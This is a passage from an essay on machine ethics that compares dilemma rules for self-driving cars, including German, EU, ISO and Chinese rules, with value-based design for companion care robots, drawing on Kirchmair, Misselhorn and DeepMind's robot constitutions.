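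It is also unclear whether a motorcyclist's helmet counts as a personal characteristic. A helmet is not part of a person's physical constitution, but the objection to using it is much the same as the objection to using age.

An end-to-end model is harder to check, because it might respond to a person's height or clothing without containing any instruction to do so. A regulator could test for this in simulation, without anyone needing to understand the network, by replacing a child with an adult who moves in exactly the same way. If this changed whom the car hit, the manufacturer would have to explain why.

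The German ban also overrides part of public opinion, because many people would spare a child before an adult. The legislature had good reason to disregard that preference, because support for it depends heavily on how researchers word the question, and because a rule about age would require the car to estimate people's ages from a brief view of them.

### Whether numbers may count

Kirchmair mainly criticizes the act for its omissions. The legislature adopted the Commission's ban on considering personal characteristics, but not its ban on offsetting victims against one another or its protection for people who have no part in creating the risk. The act also does not require a car to save the larger group.

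Suppose that a car must hit either five people ahead or one person to the side. One manufacturer programs its cars to hit the one person, another programs them to brake in their lane, and a third programs them to choose at random. All three could argue that their cars comply with section 1e, since none of the cars uses personal characteristics or puts property before life. Many German lawyers believe that the constitution forbids choosing whom to hit by comparing numbers, although the requirement to "avoid and reduce harm" might seem to favour it.

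Kirchmair argues that the state cannot remain neutral by not legislating, because manufacturers would then decide whether cars should save the larger group. If the state prohibits cars from choosing by the number of people, it lets the larger group die when the car could have saved them. If it requires cars to save the larger group, it is responsible for the deaths in the smaller one. He finds that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights neither prohibits nor requires a rule that saves the greater number, and he cautiously favours such a rule.

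One of Kirchmair's precedents is the *Finogenov* case. In 2002 Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre to overcome hostage-takers, and many hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights did not treat using the gas as in itself a violation of the right to life, because the threat was severe and the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages it endangered. A pedestrian gains nothing when a car swerves towards her to spare five strangers, so the case supports his argument less than it first appears to.

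He also argues that the law already treats the number of people killed as morally important, since it punishes genocide differently from murder. This shows that killing more people is worse, but not that anyone may kill one person to prevent several deaths. His argument from the hazard community is better, although, like Gogoll and Müller's argument, it depends on road users facing similar enough risks.

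Engineers have to be able to program whatever rule a legislature chooses. Kirchmair thinks a car might soon be able to count the people on two possible paths, but doubts that it could predict who would survive. He wants the law to contain numbers that software can use. Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair later wrote a book on regulating these dilemmas, which Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, criticises for leaving out the engineer's perspective. Hölzer would make braking, not evasive action, the default in a crash. He notes that philosophers still don't agree on why it would be permissible to redirect a vehicle towards one person, and that Thomson herself eventually gave up the view that it is.

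A braking rule has clear advantages for a regulator because it is easy to test on a track, requires no count of potential victims and leaves no room for personal characteristics. But it would need an exception, because a car should certainly steer around a child if the next lane is empty. The rule makes most sense where steering would endanger somebody else, and there it gives the same result as a strict duty of care. The drawback is that the car would brake but stay on course towards five people, even when it could reliably have steered so that it hit only one.

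### Rules outside Germany

In 2022, the European Union adopted Regulation 2022/1426, which sets binding technical rules for fully automated vehicles. Two years earlier, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) had advised the European Commission as independent experts in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The International Organization for Standardization published guidance in *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), usually known as ISO 39003. China's science ministry issued an ethics guideline for research and development in July 2025. Li (2025) describes it in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, as does Wang (2025) in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*. Britain, the United Nations and the United States have concentrated on safe driving in general.

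| Text | Binding? | Rule for dilemma cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, for type approval | No weighing of personal characteristics, and people outside the car not ranked below those inside |
| European experts' report, 2020 | No | No fixed outcomes, but a fair distribution of risk beforehand |
| ISO 39003:2023 | No | Numbers count if they clearly differ; otherwise the car responds first to whoever it detected first |
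| Chinese guideline, 2025 | No | Protect life and minimise harm |
| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, though its safety principles were still a draft in mid-2026 | None in the Act, which sets a standard of careful and competent driving |
| UN regulation on automated lane keeping | Yes, in countries that apply it | None for choosing between victims |
| US federal and state law | – | None, as of 2023 |

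The European regulation resembles the German rules and has the same gap. Kirchmair notes that cars must "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users, which might or might not mean steering towards the smaller group. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the vulnerability of road users. This plainly covers the difference between a cyclist and a car passenger. If it also covered the difference between a child and an adult, it would conflict with the ban on weighing personal characteristics.

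The EU has a separate law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) points out that the Act requires transparency and human oversight but prescribes no substantive moral rules. The paper calls for a public framework of principles to supply them.

Bonnefon had spent years asking the public about dilemmas before he chaired the European expert group, but the group did not recommend programming cars to follow the public's answers. It treats a dilemma as an extreme case of risk management, partly because nobody can say exactly when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma. By default, the group considers a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable if the car distributed risk fairly in the driving leading up to it, complied with the group's other principles, and could not reasonably have avoided the situation.

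The group judges fairness by comparing the share of harm each category of road user suffers with its share of time on the road. Suppose that cyclists account for 5 per cent of the hours people spend on the road and 10 per cent of the deaths. Their ratio is 2, and regulators could ask manufacturers to reduce it by giving cyclists more space, provided that total harm to other groups does not rise above its current level. This is a sensible way to set passing distances but, as with the Munich algorithm, the weights for everyday driving would also determine how the car acts in dilemma cases.

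ISO 39003 contains the most specific instructions, even though its opening section disclaims any guidance on the outcomes of decisions. It applies only to Level 5 vehicles, which nobody sells. Where one group is clearly larger, the car should base its decision on the number of people, which the German Ethics Commission could not agree to allow. Where the numbers are similar, ISO suggests "first in, first out", a policy from the study of queues. The car deals first with whoever it detected first and does its best for that person. This would stop a car from dithering between two people, as Winfield's robot did. But sensors may detect a small child later than an adult, or someone in dark clothes later than someone in a bright jacket, so the policy could repeatedly disadvantage the same kinds of people.

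The ISO document also prohibits the car from shielding a pedestrian from another vehicle if this would injure its own passengers. That is compatible with the Mercedes rule, because a car that fails to rescue somebody is not endangering them. Two neighbouring statements on traffic law are harder to reconcile. According to one, the car should limit harm to others even if this means breaking the law, but according to the other, it should not break the law because nobody could foresee it doing so. ISO's rule for choosing between lives also conflicts with the European regulation, because it ignores whether somebody is a vulnerable road user, which manufacturers should consider under the regulation.

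China's guideline gives priority to human life inside and outside the car. If an accident is unavoidable, the system should minimise harm to people, but neither Li's nor Wang's account mentions a rule for choosing between people. Under the guideline, human drivers remain responsible up to Level 2, and the automated system is generally responsible at Level 5. At Levels 3 and 4, the driver, the developer or the manufacturer may be liable, depending on the circumstances. A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver, so only the developer or the manufacturer could be liable.

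Britain and the draft UN regulation on automated driving both use the standard of a careful and competent driver, but that standard does not determine which of two people such a driver would hit if hitting one were unavoidable.

Kirchmair found no American rule on dilemmas at either federal or state level in 2023. Arizona does require a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. In guidance issued in September 2016, NHTSA asked manufacturers to explain voluntarily how their cars would handle conflicts between one person's safety and another's. It dropped the question when it replaced the guidance a year later.

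## Companion robots that touch people: how the problem differs

Traffic law deals with strangers who meet for a few seconds and want to stay apart. A companion robot helps a person or keeps her company at close range, often in her own home. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) lists machines that already do parts of this work. My Spoon feeds people, a Sanyo machine washes them, and RIBA lifts and moves patients. Robots that could do all the work of a carer at home were still prototypes in 2024, according to *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024).

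### When contact is the task

Driving norms keep road users apart, and models such as RSS calculate how far apart they should be. "Do not touch a person" is a sensible hard constraint for a car, but it would make a robot that helps people out of bed useless, because the robot has to touch them and apply force. Its designers have to limit where, how hard and how fast it touches people.

The best-known force limits come from factories. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits the force a robot may exert on each part of a worker's body if it accidentally traps them. The limit is 65 newtons on the face, 140 on the chest, 210 on the back and 220 on the thighs. Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a litre of water. In 2025 ISO incorporated this material into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot systems.

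These limits suit a worker who gets in a robot's way, but not a person who needs lifting. Someone who weighs 70 kg presses down with about 690 newtons. A robot holding her under the back and thighs within both limits could support only 430 newtons, the weight of a 44 kg person. To lift her, it has to exceed the factory limits and spread her weight over broad, padded supports. The limits can also be too high. The accompanying pressure limits come from tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, and a 90-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones may be injured at pressures well below them.

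Personal care robots have had their own safety standard, ISO 13482, since 2014, but a robot's compliance with it does not show that a person wants the robot to touch her. The standard covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not medical devices. ISO later began revising it to cover service robots more generally.

Stopping is also harder for the robot. A car in trouble can usually brake, but a robot that stops while moving someone between a bed and a wheelchair leaves them in the air. Misselhorn wants a care robot to turn itself off if it detects a safety problem. That works for a robot that gives reminders, but one that is holding a person must put them down first. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (2026) argues that robots need fail-safe mechanisms and ways for a human to intervene in time, because their failures can injure someone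 immediately.

A robot's touch can wrong a person without hurting them. Suppose a man says he would rather dress himself, but a robot gently pulls a sleeve over his arm anyway. The robot has ignored his decision about his own body. TU Dresden (2025) asks whether a robot may touch a person on the shoulder on its own initiative or should only respond when the person acts first. This question has no equivalent in traffic law, because people don't consent to being hit by cars.

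### Living with one person for months

An automated car detects little about the people around it beyond their size, position and speed, and German law forbids it to weigh their personal characteristics when harm is unavoidable. A companion robot needs to account for personal characteristics, such as its user's weak left hip or dislike of being woken before eight.

A companion robot can also ask "Shall I help you up?", because it usually has time to, whereas a car about to crash has no time to consult anybody. The answer often settles the moral question without the robot having to weigh any values. The robot still needs some rule about when to ask, because one that asked before every movement would be unbearable.

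Designers of companion robots also have far fewer existing norms to rely on than car makers do. Driving has traffic codes, court rulings and jury instructions. General law applies in the home too, and handling a competent adult against her will may be an assault. But no statute settles whether a robot should wait outside the bathroom, or tell a daughter that her father skipped lunch. Families work such things out without writing them down, and two households may settle them in opposite ways.

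A companion robot can do its job badly even if it never injures anyone. In 2005 Christopher Cloos proposed the Utilibot, a home robot that would choose the actions that best promoted its user's health and wellbeing. It would constantly monitor the user's pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and could call for help at the first signs of a stroke. Misselhorn objects that the proposal does not even address how this monitoring fits with the user's privacy. Some people would accept a slightly higher risk of dying alone to avoid being watched.

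Attachment is another concern. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describe the worry that a robot that seems to care deceives its user, because it cannot return her affection. It may also displace the human company that helps reduce stress and prevent cognitive decline. In one example, a robot gives an elderly woman the wrong advice about what to wear and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print under which customers use the robot at their own risk. The woman had come to rely on the robot as she would on a person who looked after her, whereas a taxi passenger expects only a safe ride.

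It is hard to know how common such problems will be. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* notes that much of the research on ethics and human reactions to robots has looked only at short-term encounters. Some of the effects may also be good. Parviainen and Pirhonen (2017) think that robots should not replace caregivers but might help them and their clients have deeper physical interactions. For instance, a nurse who no longer has to do the heavy lifting might have more time to hold a patient's hand.

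### Misselhorn's case for following the user's values

Catrin Misselhorn, a German philosopher, starts from what John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that even people who think carefully and in good faith disagree about moral questions. She argues that if a decision mainly affects one person, that person has a right to make it by their own values, and it would be paternalistic for experts to make it for them. A car's decisions affect strangers who never accepted its owner's values, so generally binding law must govern them. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) set out a design for a robot that adapts to its user, and for this reason she warned against transferring the design to self-driving cars.

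She has also proposed three guidelines for moral machines in general:

1. They should promote human autonomy and not interfere with it.
2. They should not make decisions about the life and death of humans.
3. Humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

Misselhorn applies the second guideline to cars as well as weapons. Like Patrick Lin, she compares crash optimisation to a weapon's targeting system, and this resemblance is a good reason to reject crash optimisation. But no design can keep machines out of life-and-death decisions entirely. A car that always brakes in its lane may kill the person ahead, and a care robot that waits an hour before reporting that its user has stopped moving may let the user die. The guideline is workable if it means only that a machine should not choose which of several people to sacrifice.

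The third guideline is hard to satisfy by having someone supervise the machine. Misselhorn doubts that people can watch a system constantly and step in within seconds. She also thinks it is unfair to hold users fully responsible because they pressed a button, when the programmers did more to determine what the machine would do.

Her elder-care design has four steps:

1. Researchers interview elderly people about which values matter to them in care. Focus groups then help to correct answers distorted by hardship, for example from people who feel too useless to deserve help.
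2. They write scenarios in which these values conflict, such as how often a robot should check on someone who is not moving.
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into algorithms.
4. The user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the robot infers how she ranks the values. It keeps adjusting this profile as they live together.

The list of values is fixed in advance and draws on Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's work on the capabilities people need to flourish. The robot learns only how much weight its user gives to each value. If she cares more about independence than health, it intervenes less. She can override any of its decisions. Misselhorn calls the result a moral avatar, meaning an extension of the user's moral character.

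The design is a proposal that neither paper tests with users. It is meant only for people who are physically frail but mentally able to make basic decisions about their lives. This excludes people with advanced dementia, who need a great deal of care and would find it hardest to correct a robot that has misunderstood them.

### A refused antibiotic

Misselhorn's proposal is partly a reply to Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics. The Andersons score each possible action from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

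In Misselhorn's example, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to prevent complications, and the patient refuses it for religious reasons. The complications would not be very serious, and the patient understands the consequences. The carer can accept her refusal or keep trying to persuade her.

| Action | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
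| Keep persuading | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

With equal weights, persuading the patient scores one point more than accepting her refusal. But if autonomy has a weight of *w* and the other duties each have a weight of 1, accepting scores 2*w* − 2 and persuading scores 2 − *w*, so accepting scores higher whenever *w* is above 4/3. For example, a patient who values her autonomy 1.5 times as much as each of the other duties would have her refusal accepted.

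The Andersons gave a learning program ethics experts' judgements on four of the 18 possible cases, instead of letting patients set the weights. The program derived a principle that matched the experts' judgements on the other 14. In a later version, scoring at least one point better on avoiding harm is enough to make an action preferable, whatever its effect on autonomy. Under that rule, given the scores above, the carer should keep persuading the patient. Misselhorn doubts that anyone has the expertise to make such decisions for other people, and her robot would learn the weights from the patient.

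In this case, though, the robot hardly needs a profile. The patient is competent and has said no, which normally settles the matter in medical ethics, so a simple rule to respect a clear refusal would work better than any sum. A profile is more useful when she has said nothing, perhaps because she is dozing or has forgotten the time.

The Andersons built a reminder system, EthEl, for such situations. A doctor or nurse enters the time the patient should take the medicine, how much harm a missed dose could do, and how soon. EthEl keeps recalculating how far each duty is at stake, and issues a reminder or alerts a relative or doctor only when the duties, on balance, favour it. It might phone someone within hours about a late heart drug, and might never do so about a late vitamin pill. The Andersons also used the method in Nao, a robot 58 cm tall that can bring patients their medicine. Misselhorn's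 profile could adjust the thresholds, so that a patient who dislikes fuss gets fewer reminders.

If the infection were contagious, the patient's values alone could not settle the decision. Her refusal could endanger her cleaner and her grandchildren, whose interests also count. The robot would need a rule that applied to everyone, as a car does.

### Should the ethics grow out of the interaction?

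The philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano think that even a preset list of values, like the one Misselhorn gives the robot, is the wrong starting point. In *Living with Robots* (Dumouchel and Damiano, 2017), they propose an alternative called "synthetic ethics". They expect people and social robots to change one another as they live together, and they think new moral rules should come out of that process.

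The argument depends on an unusual theory of emotion. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, treat emotions as ways in which agents coordinate with each other, not as private events that facial expressions either show truthfully or fake. On this view, a robot and a person who respond to each other's expressions have a limited but genuine social relationship. This is a reply to critics of social robots, such as the American sociologist Sherry Turkle, who hold that a robot's affection is fake because nothing inside the machine corresponds to it.

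They also complain that condemning every social robot as a deception makes it impossible to distinguish good ones, such as a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills, from bad ones, such as a sex robot that simulates rape. They argue that ethics should not be reduced to applying a "pre-determined set of rules" to a new technology. They want researchers to run experiments with people and robots, study the moral aspects of the behaviour that emerges, and use what they learn to improve the robots.

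DeLancey (2018), in a review also called *Living with Robots*, attacks Dumouchel and Damiano's theory of emotion. He objects that people fake emotions all the time, some of them for a living, and that people also have emotions when they are alone, such as terror at a flood or sadness that a favourite tree has fallen. He finds the theory's weakest point in the book's comparison of life with an emotional robot to a child's relationship with a stuffed toy. If taking part in such a relationship is all there is to having an emotion, he argues, the toy has emotions too, and we owe it moral respect. DeLancey fears that companies will sell robots that constantly smile and praise their owners, and that people will neglect one another to look after the robots. He thinks the right response would be to point out that these robots feel nothing, but the theory rules out that response.

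DeLancey is right about emotion, but his objections do not rule out the practical proposal. A designer can believe that a robot feels nothing and still learn from months of living with it how often it should speak, or how it should warn somebody before taking her arm. Nobody could have written all of that down beforehand. But before the robot first lifts or touches anyone, designers have to set the maximum force of a lift and establish that users can refuse to be touched. Otherwise, the people who depend on the robot would bear the risks of the experiment.

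Dumouchel has since raised a different doubt about rules for robots. In *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel* (Huby and Ervas, 2025), he says that treating problems as ethical often hides the political decisions behind them. For example, supporters usually justify care robots by the shortage of caregivers, but Misselhorn points out that a country could also let in more migrants to do the work. Even a well-designed value profile would not give the user a say in that decision.

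### Written constitutions for robots

Robots that use a language model to choose their actions can take moral instructions in ordinary sentences. In January 2024, Google DeepMind announced a "Robot Constitution", a set of safety prompts for the model to follow when choosing a robot's tasks. *Google writes ‘Robot Constitution’ to govern its AI* (Snyder, 2024) reports that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics partly inspired it.

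The following year, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether software could write better constitutions than people. They created undesirable situations from pictures of real places and hospital reports of injuries. Their software generated rules from real-world data, then automatically amended them to add nuance. The researchers used their ASIMOV Benchmark to measure how often a model's judgements of robot behaviour agreed with people's. The best generated constitution produced 84.3 per cent agreement, more than human-written constitutions or no constitution. They also showed a robot rejecting actions that its constitution forbade.

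This is encouraging, but the best model still disagreed with people about one time in six, which is far too often for a rule that protects someone from being dropped. An instruction such as "handle her gently" also doesn't specify how many newtons the motors should apply, so a robot that lifts people needs fixed force limits underneath its constitution.

Constitutions seem better suited to household norms. Users and relatives can read them and add a line such as "stay out of the bathroom unless I call". On its project page, *Generating Robot Constitutions*, the team does not advocate a single universal constitution. That fits Misselhorn's view that two users may reasonably want different things, although a user should not be able to delete the rules that protect her visitors.

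### Cases that blur the contrast

Robotaxis already face one of Misselhorn's care scenarios when passengers fall asleep. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a man who fell asleep in a Waymo car in Los Angeles. His trip took six minutes, and firefighters woke him nearly an hour after it ended. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers before calling the emergency services. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Only about 3 per cent ended with a trip to hospital, according to PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket*.

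A taxi driver could have shaken the man's shoulder, but the car cannot touch him and has no information about how he sleeps, so the company treats silence as a possible emergency. At these rates, about 32 calls tie up emergency crews for every one that ends with someone being taken to hospital. Yet if the company had let people sleep, about three passengers in Austin would have gone without help they may have needed.

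A passenger could reasonably choose some of this in advance, for example by asking the company to call her partner first. Unlike the ethical knob, such a setting would put hardly anyone but herself at risk. But her preferences would not settle every question about what happens inside the car, because people outside it can also have an interest in the decision. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it.

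A delivery robot on a pavement meets strangers, as a car does, and should not touch them. But at 6 km/h, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking of 2 m/s², it can stop in about 1.2 metres, so it will hardly ever have to choose whom to hit. Its everyday problems are closer to those of a household robot, such as who should step aside on a narrow pavement, or whether it may wait on the dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs. Pedestrians mostly settle these things by unwritten custom. The robot cannot learn one user's preferences, because it keeps meeting different people, so a city may have to write down rules that pedestrians have never needed among themselves.

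In *Virtual carers for the elderly*, Pirni and colleagues cite the roboticist Matthias Scheutz's expectation that robot assistants will face moral dilemmas with no good option. They imagine a fire breaking out in the kitchen while a patient has guests, when the care robot can save only one person. They think the robot should consider everyone's wellbeing, not only its owner's, but worry that this would make people less willing to buy it. The surveys on cars that would sacrifice their passengers found much the same conflict.

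Human carers can have good reasons to favour one person. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a husband who could save either his wife or a stranger would have "one thought too many" if he first asked whether morality allowed him to prefer his wife. A robot does not love its owner, so this argument does not apply to it. If she cannot walk and her guests can, her greater need is a reason for the robot to go to her first. If all of them are equally helpless, her value profile might let her put her guests first. It should not let her put herself ahead of them, for much the same reason that a German car may not put its passengers ahead of the people outside it. Whichever rule it follows, the robot should not hesitate between people as Winfield's did.

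### Which differences affect the need for moral rules

Physical contact calls for different safety engineering and makes consent a central requirement, but it matters less than it first seems because a robot can meet both demands with force limits and a firm rule against touching people who refuse. Knowing a user for a long time matters mainly because the robot can learn what she wants. It also gives her time to become attached to the robot, which is a reason to limit what companies may design it to pretend.

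Who bears the consequences of a decision matters more than the place or the type of machine, which are only rough guides to how it should be made. A decision that affects only the user can follow her own values, whether she is at home or asleep in a taxi, but one that puts other people at risk needs a common rule, even if it arises in her bedroom.

The availability of good norms matters just as much. A car can handle most moral decisions by following traffic law and driving carefully, and it rarely has to weigh one person's safety against another's in an emergency. A care robot may have to balance its user's health against her privacy or independence several times a day, with no code to follow. It can often ask her, but she will sometimes be asleep, confused or unable to answer. The robot therefore needs explicit moral instructions more than the car does, though few would concern whom to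 save.
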